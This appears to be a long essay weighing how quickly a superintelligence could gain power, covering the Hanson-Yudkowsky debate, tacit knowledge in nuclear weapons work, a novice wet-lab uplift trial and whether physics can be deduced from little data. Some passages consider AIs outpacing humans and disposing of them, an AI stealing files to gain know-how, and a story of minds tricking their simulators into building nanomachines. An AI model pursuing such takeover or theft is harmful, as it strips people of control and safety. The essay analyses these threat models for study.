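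In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky compared a laptop, which runs at about two billion steps a second, with neurons, which fire about two hundred times a second. He assumed that a machine could think a million times faster than a person, which would fit a year of thought into 31 seconds. (He added that all the time since Socrates would pass in about 8 hours, but at that rate it would take about 21.) The comparison is weak evidence that a machine could think that fast, because one processor step is a tiny piece of arithmetic and a single thought may require an enormous number of them. The relevant speed is how quickly a whole system finishes a chain of reasoning.

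Yudkowsky also argued that having more minds is a poor substitute for having better ones. By his figures, a human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot compete with one human. Enlarging one brain evidently achieved something that adding separate brains does not. If copies of an AI could communicate only as people do, a million of them might be more like a very large workforce than one much greater mind. They might do better if they could exchange their internal states directly.

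The kind of advantage an AI has matters for safety. If its power comes from running many copies, people can limit it by controlling the supply of computers or restricting how the copies work together. Those measures would do less against a single system whose plans nobody can understand.

### Content or architecture

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson spent months debating whether a single AI project could improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and later material, including a summary by Kaj Sotala. Much of the disagreement was about whether architecture or content matters more, where architecture is the general design of a thinking process and content is everything specific it has learned, from facts to methods for particular jobs.

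Yudkowsky thought that architecture was decisive, and his main evidence was the chimpanzee. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA and have nearly all the same brain areas, only smaller. They have some skills that humans lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch, but they don't outperform humans in any field of science. He concluded that a mind missing a small part of the architecture can't compete, however much relevant content it has. AI might likewise be missing only a few pieces. In 2011 he guessed that it needed about ten more insights, each comparable to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. The team that found the last of them might, on its own, build an AI that could improve its own design.

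Hanson thought that useful minds, like useful tools, need a huge amount of content that no small team could produce. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build still better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few deep insights were enough for runaway improvement, this team should have been a strong candidate to achieve it, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

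Hanson used a version of the threshold argument to explain why chimpanzees fell behind humans. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, such as language and free hands, and that humans reached that point first. Chimpanzees could not copy humans well enough to benefit. When farming and industry spread, by contrast, latecomers still made large gains. Hanson expects AI to be more like farming and industry, with competitors who learn from each other.

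Hanson also considered the possibility that Yudkowsky was partly right. Suppose there were twenty deep insights, each of which doubled an AI's effectiveness and so helped it find the next. Together they would make the AI about a million times more effective, which Hanson thought would still not let one AI take over the world. By a crude headcount, a project that began with the ability of ten people would end up with that of ten million. That is a tiny fraction of humanity but not far from the number of professional researchers in the world, so the project might do a great deal of science while still producing far less than the rest of humanity.

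Later AI did not clearly vindicate either Hanson or Yudkowsky. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff wrote down common knowledge by hand for a computer to use. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the debate, quotes his expectation that serious attempts at AI would import Cyc's knowledge. Language models instead acquired their content by training on enormous amounts of text. This supports Hanson's view that content matters, though a fairly simple general architecture could absorb it. The transformer, the architecture that made this practical, was a major insight from one company, Google. But Google's researchers published it in 2017 and rivals soon built on it, so the insight did not give Google a lasting lead.

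The comparison with tigers could hold even if Hanson wins this debate. He was arguing that no single AI would race ahead of all the others, so he explicitly left out the advantages of running on computers, which every AI team would have. Yudkowsky replied that the AIs could still race ahead of humans as a group, and might then find it convenient to get rid of them. Hanson answered that AIs would need laws and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would be reluctant to threaten those institutions by attacking people. Yudkowsky doubted this, because he thinks much human cooperation depends on a sense of honour that AIs might not have. If Hanson is right about content but wrong about institutions, humans could end up like the tigers without any single AI being in charge.

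### Civilisation as the problem-solver

Chollet made a related argument in his 2017 essay, to which MIRI published a reply by Yudkowsky. He wrote that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves", which also includes books, computers and other people. He argued that no individual human could build an AI, though civilisation might after a very long effort. He expected the resulting AI to contribute to that process as people do, without being able to build something greater by itself.

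Windows on Theory's *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) partly agrees, noting that the people who changed history usually needed more than intelligence. Similarly, Foresight Institute's *The software of civilization* describes minds as mostly cultural software and predicts that a machine able to think like an individual human will add one more human's effort.

One more human's effort would change very little, but anyone who can run one such machine can run as many as their computers can support, and the copies could form a collective of their own. Yudkowsky says it hardly matters whether a system is a hundred agents or one, so long as it pursues its goals coherently. Patel gave Henrich the example of an unusually good engineering firm. Companies struggle to reproduce such a firm's culture, and even the firm itself tends to lose it as people leave. If all the staff were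 AIs, someone could copy the entire firm a thousand times and give each copy a different problem.

Yudkowsky also doubts that human groups are as hard to beat as Chollet implies. In the game "Kasparov versus the World", the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. The game shows that large groups can waste most of their combined brainpower. Still, chess suits a lone expert unusually well, because thousands of people can't divide up one move the way a company divides up the design of an aircraft.

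Magnus Vinding accepts that collectives can be superintelligent but draws a less alarming conclusion. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who calls Intel a self-improving superintelligence because its people and computers design faster chips that then help them design the next ones. Yet Intel did not pull far ahead of the rest of the economy, and its growth slowed as it got larger. Vinding thinks a million times as many software designers would soon run into shortages of hardware and energy. This is a serious objection to predictions of very fast growth, but it is less reassuring about AI's power relative to humans, since Intel's staff were human and the company couldn't copy its best engineers.

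Henrich sees promise in AI as a cultural learner, although he told Patel that he had no strong opinions about it. He agreed that AI could greatly expand the "collective brain", his term for a network of people who share and improve ideas, but he had doubts about where the new ideas would come from. Many human innovations began as copying mistakes, and others came from chance meetings. He mentioned a study of Silicon Valley in which firms were more likely to cite each other's patents when their employees went to the same coffee shops. He worried that a population of very similar AIs would have too few accidents and outside shocks, though he thought running many different variants might partly fix this.

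Patel suggested that a single superintelligence would be less powerful than people expect, and Henrich agreed. Patel then pointed out that no amount of cultural evolution would lead chimpanzees to the scientific method. Henrich agreed again, adding that their genes would have to evolve along with their culture. So even on Henrich's account, the abilities of a collective's members limit what it can learn. This leaves open what a collective with more capable members could do.

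### Premises that can be tested

The threshold argument holds only if the benefits of better learning fall off sharply above the human level. Researchers could test this by running chains of AI agents like the chains of students with the wheel, letting each agent pass on only its notes, and choosing a problem that is not in the training data. If the results kept improving long after human chains had levelled off, that would be evidence against the argument. Researchers could also test Henrich's worry about uniform populations by varying the number of agents and how similar they are.

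Hanson's argument depends on progress coming in many small pieces that competitors can copy. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (AI Impacts, 2019), he said that other technologies have progressed this way. The performance of the best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly, and its largest jumps made up only a small part of the total gain. He said he would reconsider if someone found single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

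Yudkowsky's version depends on one project gaining a lead that others cannot close in time. Years of close competition between AI companies would be only weak evidence against it, because he expects the decisive jump to come after a threshold that nobody has reached. The broader worry about AIs as a group assumes instead that their advantages in speed, copying and sharing add up to more power than people can match, even people using ordinary AI tools.

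Deutsch's claim is the hardest to test, since people can't list the ideas they are unable to have. Experts could study an AI's discovery and see whether they come to understand it. If they did, that would support his claim in that case, but he could always attribute a failure to too little time or memory.

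## How much of human technology can be learned from the written record?

A language model learns from much of what people have written, so a superintelligence developed from one would start with more knowledge than the human raised in the jungle. It would have read the metallurgy textbooks, the patents and the repair manuals. How much technology it could learn this way depends on how much of it people have written down.

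### What people leave out

Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, copy, and pass on as documents or files. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice or by working beside others and have not fully written down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, whose definitions appear in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, say that perhaps it can't all be written down. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle can't say how they do it.

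Science depends on this kind of skill too. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers about it in the 1930s, but other laboratories often couldn't build one without hiring someone who had worked with Lawrence. Sometimes the skill is later built into a machine. When PCR, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a PCR machine and learn to operate it. An AI that could buy the machine would get most of the skill with it, as people do, but it wouldn't get the same skill by reading about PCR.

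The written record also leaves out failures. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that daily laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, while existing tests of AI use charts and images that scientists selected for their papers. *AquiLLM* (2026), which describes software for capturing research groups' know-how, reports that these groups rarely document their working methods in full. Companies often prefer to keep a method secret because a patent makes the invention public in exchange for 20 years of exclusive rights (Vels 2026, *Trade secrets*).

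An AI could fill some of these gaps by asking people, paying them or stealing their files, since a secret recipe or a failed experiment may take only a page to describe. But a complete list of a factory's suppliers would not make any of them trust a new customer or rush an order as a favour. Somebody would also still have to build any machine the AI read about, however good the description.

### Nuclear weapons on paper and in practice

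In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design one from public sources. The project, called the Nth Country Experiment, was meant to show what a small country could do without secret information. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published declassified records of it, a third physicist joined in 1965 and one of the original two left in 1966. The physicists could get help with computing, but they could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody would give away an answer by looking surprised.

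The experiment was supposed to last a year but took about three. When it ended in 1967, a Livermore weapons designer told the physicists that their bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Nobody built the bomb that the three physicists designed. The project estimated that the plants to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The physicists were also unusually able, in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the experiment's editor, James Frank, doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, they knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of later publications. Even so, they saw no way to produce a credible design for a thermonuclear weapon, the more powerful kind, without testing.

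MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argue that if designers stopped working and died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and that making them again would partly involve reinventing them. A later version of the study, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, draws on the wartime history of Los Alamos, interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories, and the nuclear programmes of other countries.

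The physicists at Los Alamos had expected the design work to be easy. Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to bother joining. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them for engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet designers tried to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

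The Soviet case is imperfect evidence about tacit knowledge, because the country also had to create a nuclear industry after a devastating war, which would have taken years even with perfect know-how. Livermore is a better example. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet Dennis reports that their first two tests failed. One of the devices did not knock down the tower it stood on. This example is also imperfect, because the staff were deliberately trying unfamiliar designs. Dennis adds that the American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and had only about 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War.

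The two studies differ mostly in how they describe the situation. The Nth Country Experiment shows that capable people can produce a plausible design using a library. MacKenzie and Spinardi show how much skill people need to turn a basic design into a working object and to judge the effects of a small change. They accept that some of this skill can come from civilian nuclear power or ordinary military engineering, and that someone willing to take short cuts might make a crude device reasonably quickly. Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge probably would not stop a weapons programme, though it would cause more early failures and add time and cost.

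The Soviet programme also gives a rough idea of how long it takes to recreate missing skills. The work took years rather than centuries because the Soviet Union already had excellent physicists and a government willing to spend almost anything. An AI trying to do the same would need comparable help from people or machines.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a language model can supply what beginners lack. The study recruited 153 people in the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

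The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), which was not a significant difference.

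The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the language-model group and 12% of the other group to succeed, so they overestimated both the novices and the models.

The secondary results suggest a small benefit from language models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with language models also got through more of the steps in most tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that a language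 model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The cell-growing result is also evidence that tacit knowledge isn't an absolute barrier. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique, and how to recognise healthy cells by eye, from a mentor. More than half of the internet-only group managed it without one. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. The human record includes video, and watching someone handle a flask may teach things that a written protocol doesn't.

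The trial did not test whether a novice could set up a laboratory or buy the materials, because the researchers provided both. It also used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported a new analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, people first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made it look as though poor lab technique was the main problem. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, then used those instead. Only 29 people used a combination in their last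 attempt that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41% rather than 21%.

Those 29 may have been more careful than the rest, so their 41% success rate could overstate how well the others would have done in the lab. Still, the models' bad advice evidently caused some of the failures that seemed to show a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think a new trial could find a larger benefit. But manual skill would remain a problem, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed.

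### What newer models add

Language models already help novices a great deal with problems that require no physical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has helped researchers less in the laboratory.

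Deciding what to do next is another skill that scientists mostly learn on the job. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 decisions from the private records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the information that had been available at the time, and asked them for the next step. Because the records are unlikely to be on the open internet, the agents could not just remember the answers. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which came from what each laboratory had actually decided. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. They did have much of the relevant knowledge, because one-sentence hints were enough to bring it out. (The laboratory's decision was not necessarily the best one, so a low score doesn't always mean a bad choice.)

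An AI can also practise for itself if people connect it to equipment. In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory, which ran more than 36,000 of them in six months. The project cut the cost of making a protein to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that the biggest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat. But the human staff improved two of the ingredients at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from reading.

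AI may also help make tacit knowledge explicit. In an experiment described in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), language models wrote guidelines based on what expert tutors do, and novice tutors used those guidelines to respond to students' mistakes. Tutoring happens in words, so it is a much easier case than sterile technique.

### An Industrial Revolution in Rome

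In his April 2025 conversation with Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who directs the AI Futures Project, Patel imagined that the emperor Constantine wanted the Roman Empire to have an Industrial Revolution and had somehow worked out that this required machines. Patel thought Constantine would have no idea what to do next.

Kokotajlo liked the analogy and changed it slightly. He imagined sending modern people back to Rome who know roughly what happened in the Industrial Revolution but have never built any of the machines. History took about 2,000 years to get there without them, he said, so doing it in 200 years would be a tenfold speed-up and doing it in 20 would be a hundredfold one. He did not know which was more realistic. (Counting from Constantine's reign, the wait was closer to 1,450 years, so 200 years would be a speed-up of about seven.)

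Patel said he would rather send those people than a superintelligence that knew nothing about later history. He thinks knowing even the rough sequence of inventions, such as steam engines and then railways, is extremely valuable because inventors generally did not work from a plan. Thomas Newcomen and James Watt tinkered with steam engines before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. Progress also often depends on unrelated industries. Deep learning, for example, needed chips that existed because people wanted better video games.

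Kokotajlo would send the superintelligence. He thinks it could work out much of the sequence from first principles, including that burning fuel to make steam could drive machines and that cars would matter greatly to an economy. He also expects it to be better than any human at learning by doing, so it would need fewer attempts to learn the same amount. Against Patel's account of invention as tinkering, he argued that small AI start-ups with a clear vision have repeatedly beaten big companies that had more researchers and could run more experiments, which should rarely happen if progress were mostly luck.

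Alexander agreed with Kokotajlo and emphasised "research taste", the ability to pick the most promising of a thousand possible experiments. He said lucky discoveries usually come to very clever people who have spent years on something related, so greater intelligence makes such discoveries more likely. He also expects a superintelligence to replace many physical tests with simulations, although in Rome it would not have modern computers to run them.

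The start-up example supports Kokotajlo's argument less than it seems to. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI with years of experience, so their success also fits the view that know-how spreads when people move between organizations.

Some of the knowledge in Patel's outline was already available in Rome. More than two centuries before Constantine, Hero of Alexandria described a ball that spun when steam escaped from it, but nobody built an industry on it. The time travellers would know that steam was worth years of effort, much as the Livermore physicists knew that a bomb was possible. But they would still have to work out with Roman craftsmen how to make good enough iron and an accurate cylinder. For that work, a faster learner seems more useful than someone who has heard of railways. Kokotajlo's claim that the superintelligence would have guessed the rest is harder to assess, because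 cars look obvious to people who have seen them.

A real superintelligence would have both advantages when using existing technology, since it would be clever and have read the history. It would lack Patel's outline only for technology that nobody has built yet. Alexander had cited China's rapid growth since Deng Xiaoping's reforms as evidence that an economy can advance quickly. Patel replied that China could copy technology from the West, whereas AIs can't copy nanobots from aliens. Kokotajlo was himself less confident about nanobots than about ordinary robots, which several companies already make.

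### Whether practice is necessary at all

Kokotajlo says a superintelligence would need less practice. A stronger view is that practice is never necessary in principle. Someone who knows exactly how a situation works and what they want to achieve already has all the information they need to work out what to do, so practice can help only by showing people how a situation works. For instance, someone who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre is a good first move without playing a game.

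Nobody gets a list of rules describing how a blast furnace or a human liver works. Drug companies already use computers to screen molecules, and most of the drugs they select still fail, many of them in tests on rats and mice. Even knowing the rules may not be enough. The rules of chess fit on a page, but using them to work out the best move can take an enormous amount of calculation.

Defenders of the stronger view can reply that people may learn the rules without testing the invention itself. A rocket designer could study fuels, metals and air flow in small experiments that look nothing like rockets, then build a rocket that works the first time. Engineers build prototypes because that is usually cheaper than running all those separate experiments. This reply is reasonable, but it still relies on experiments, and defenders have not produced an example of a major physical invention made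 without any trial and error.

Critics also say that people can measure the world only with limited precision, so some details will always be missing from a plan. Defenders answer that if a technology depends on details nobody can measure, trial and error can't produce it either. This answer seems wrong because people can try several recipes and keep the one that works without measuring what made it work. Henrich thinks cassava processing spread this way. A superintelligence could do this too, but it would have to make the attempts or find a record of someone else making them.

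## How much of nature can be worked out from little data?

A mind that replaced prototypes with small experiments would still have to learn the rules of nature from observation. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could learn far more than people do from the same observations, so it would need far fewer. His best-known example is a falling apple.

### A message from the stars

*That Alien Message*, a short story Yudkowsky published in 2008, takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale. Starting one night, one star every second becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, and people suspect the sequence is a binary message. It stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than most phone photos.

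The message seems to be a picture. After years of work, scientists' two main theories are that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space and that it shows a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules. A second picture arrives ten years after the first, and only the five-dimensional theory fits it. The third picture shows how the objects' speeds are changing, which forces physicists to revise their equations substantially. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

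The senders turn out to be slow and rather stupid aliens who are running our universe on a computer. The humans persuade them to provide internet access, then read their physics papers and trick someone into mixing some vials that arrived in the post, which starts the construction of tiny machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still consider Newton's theory more likely, but relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that it might guess the theory from a single frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

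The humans in the story have advantages besides intelligence. They live through half a billion years in three alien days, so they think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. They learn an enormous amount from a little data, but they still can't choose between their two best theories until the second picture arrives, and when they finally build something, they rely on the aliens' laboratories and published experiments.

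### What three frames can show

In general relativity, mass curves space and time, and falling objects follow the straightest possible paths. Newton described gravity as a force that pulls masses together and weakens with the square of the distance. The two theories predict almost exactly the same motion for a falling apple.

Suppose that a webcam takes 30 frames a second and shows the apple's position to within about 1 mm. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the distances the apple has fallen in the three frames, and *τ* is the thirtieth of a second between frames, the apple's acceleration is

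(*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₃) / *τ*²

On Earth, the part in brackets comes to about 10.9 mm. The middle position counts double, so the errors in the three positions combine to about 2.4 mm, which makes the acceleration uncertain by about 22%. Three frames show that the apple speeds up as it falls, but not much more.

Relativity's correction to Newton at the Earth's surface is about *GM*/(*rc*²), or 7 parts in 10 billion, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *r* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. The webcam's error is about 300 million times larger. To detect the correction in three frames, the camera would have to locate the apple to within about three trillionths of a metre, a small fraction of the width of an atom. Filming more apples helps only slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so detecting the correction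 would take more than 300 million years of continuous footage. Even then, the footage would not distinguish relativity from Newton's theory, because under Newton's theory a very slightly heavier Earth would make the apple fall in the same way.

Three frames therefore can't confirm general relativity, but Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would think of it. Thinking of a theory requires no measurements. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the nineteenth century, decades before Einstein used it. But to build technology with a theory, the superintelligence must also be able to distinguish the true theory from the countless false ones it has thought of.

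Yudkowsky's superintelligence is Bayesian: it gives each theory a probability and updates that probability as evidence comes in. His upper limit for such a mind is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that covers every theory a computer program can express. A theory whose program is *K* bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−*K*), so each extra bit halves its weight. The ideal reasoner then multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory gave to the actual observations. No real computer could do this, because there are infinitely many programs.

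This accounting can make data look more informative than it is. General relativity might fit into about 8,000 bits, and a single frame from a basic webcam contains about 7 million, but nearly all of those describe things like the apple's colour and the lighting. On average, a measurement favours the true theory over a rival by about 0.72*δ*² bits, where *δ* is the gap between their predictions divided by the measurement error. For relativity and Newton's theory, *δ* is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so three frames provide about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits of evidence for relativity. A mind that thought Newton's theory a thousand times more likely than relativity before seeing the frames would hold essentially the same odds afterwards.

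### titotal's objections

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticised Yudkowsky's claim, but read it as stronger than Yudkowsky's wording. In titotal's reading, three frames would make Newtonian gravity a leading theory, and one frame of an apple plus one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. Against this version, titotal argues that the superintelligence would not even get as far as Newton.

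Newton's theory implies that all masses attract each other, but a video of two falling apples shows no sign of this. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, which would move each apple about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds if nothing else acted on them. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead balls, an extremely sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air. titotal's broader point is that an experimenter has to isolate one cause from the others, which nobody can do afterwards by thinking harder about an unsuitable video.

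Many other theories explain the apple's fall. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might attract every object equally. Newton's explanation requires something outside the frame that is about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in it. Even a mind that guessed there was a planet could not see how the pull changes with distance, because under Newton's law gravity weakens by only about 3 parts in 10 million for each metre of height.

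titotal also played a trick on readers, inviting them to work out how a superintelligence could deduce relativity from two pictures, then revealing that both were computer-generated. The software included neither theory of gravity, so a mind that confidently deduced either one from them would have been wrong.

Some readers replied that titotal was making the superintelligence ignore useful evidence, since real footage includes shadows, reflections and a background. A force that weakens with the square of the distance is a natural guess in three-dimensional space, because an influence that spreads out evenly covers an area that grows with the square of the distance. Imagining something large outside the frame isn't strange either. Others would have started with light, since the colours of sunlight could hint at quantum theory and the behaviour of light could lead through electromagnetism to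 relativity. titotal answered that a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, too few to reconstruct a spectrum, and the reader who had raised the idea agreed that this seemed hard.

That reader also pointed to astronomers, who detect distant planets from slight dips in starlight and can tell what a star is made of. Astronomers do learn a lot from a little light, but as titotal said, they can do this because physicists had already worked out the relevant laws through experiments on Earth.

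titotal accepts that an AI with the same experimental results as human scientists could deduce the laws of physics much faster than they did. The dispute is about whether it could do so without those results.

### Which theory is simpler?

Since three frames can't separate Newton from Einstein, a Bayesian's preference between them depends on which theory was simpler to begin with. One reader doubted that Newton has the advantage most people assume. Both theories predict Newton's force law in ordinary conditions, so observing that law favours neither. Einstein's equation is also short:

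*R*ᵢₖ − ½*g*ᵢₖ*R* = −*κT*ᵢₖ

The left side of Einstein's field equations describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy in it. Flat geometry may seem simpler to people mostly because they grew up with it, but a superintelligence might know curved geometry equally well. The reader added that a theory can be short even if it is hard to calculate with. A programmer simulating an apple would choose Newton's theory, but Solomonoff induction penalises only a theory's length.

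titotal replied that the symbols in Einstein's equation stand for expressions that get ugly when written out. Relativity is a natural extension of what Einstein already knew about electromagnetism and the speed of light, but a mind with three pictures wouldn't know any of that. The other reader agreed that general relativity is much more natural to someone with strong evidence for Einstein's earlier theory, special relativity, and chose not to defend the three-frame claim.

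Neither of them calculated how long the two theories would be as programs, which depends partly on the programming language. If relativity needed just 100 more bits than Newton's theory, it would start out about 10³⁰ times less likely. It would still be on the superintelligence's list, but so would an enormous number of false theories of the same length.

Another reader pointed out that the laws of physics are the short part of any explanation of a video. The mind also has to explain the camera, the planet and the existence of apples. Because Solomonoff induction penalises total length, it might rank stranger laws higher if they make the rest of the explanation shorter.

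### What Einstein had to work with

Einstein had far better evidence than a webcam could provide. He knew that all bodies fall equally fast if only gravity acts on them. Newton had tested this with pendulums to one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later tested it to one part in a billion. Bodies fall equally fast because an object's mass determines both how hard it is to push and how strongly gravity pulls it, but Newton's theory doesn't explain why mass does both.

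Einstein also had evidence that light always travels at the same speed. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had looked for changes in its speed as the Earth moved around the Sun and found none. Their result fitted James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism but not Newton's idea of time. Einstein resolved the conflict in 1905 with special relativity, in which moving clocks run slow.

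The third piece of evidence was Mercury's orbit, which slowly rotates. It rotates about 43 arcseconds a century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) faster than Newton's theory predicted. Many astronomers attributed the difference to an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan.

The step from this evidence to a theory took eight years. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes how Einstein was writing a review article in 1907 when he realised that someone falling from a roof would not feel their own weight. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which is now called the equivalence principle. It explains why objects fall at the same rate, because objects released in an accelerating spaceship all seem to fall together as the floor comes up to meet them. In 1912 Einstein realised that he needed the mathematics of curvature and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann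 for help. They found nearly the right equations but rejected them, because they mistakenly thought the equations would not agree with Newton's theory when gravity is weak. Einstein spent two more years on a worse theory before he returned to the right approach and published the final equations in November 1915.

Those two years are good evidence for Yudkowsky's general view, though not for his apple example. Einstein needed no new observations to find his mistake, so a faster and more careful mind with the same evidence could probably have finished much sooner.

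The theory then showed him where to look for confirmation. It predicts that an orbit rotates on each lap by

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

where *M* is now the Sun's mass, *a* is the orbit's average radius and *e* measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this is only about a tenth of an arcsecond, but the planet completes about 415 orbits a century, which adds up to the missing 43. The relativistic effect on an apple is too small to see, while the effect on Mercury builds up over time, and astronomers had the records. A mind that can calculate which observations would separate its theories needs fewer of them.

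Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) distinguishes relativity's explanation of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had already measured, from a true prediction. Relativity predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight twice as much as a Newtonian estimate suggested, and Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues tested this during a solar eclipse in 1919.

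A theory can also imply things its inventor does not expect. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) recounts how Einstein found in 1917 that his equations did not allow a universe that stays the same size, so he added a term that did. In 1929 Edwin Hubble's observations showed that the universe is expanding. A mind that trusted the original equations could have predicted a changing universe twelve years earlier, but testing the prediction would still have required a telescope.

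### Zahavy's missing jump

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses this history to argue that language models could not have invented general relativity. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning:

- Deduction works out what follows from given rules, as when someone calculates Mercury's orbit from Einstein's equations.
- Induction finds a general rule in many examples, such as the rule that all bodies fall equally fast.
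- Abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising fact, such as the idea that bodies fall equally because gravity and acceleration are locally the same.

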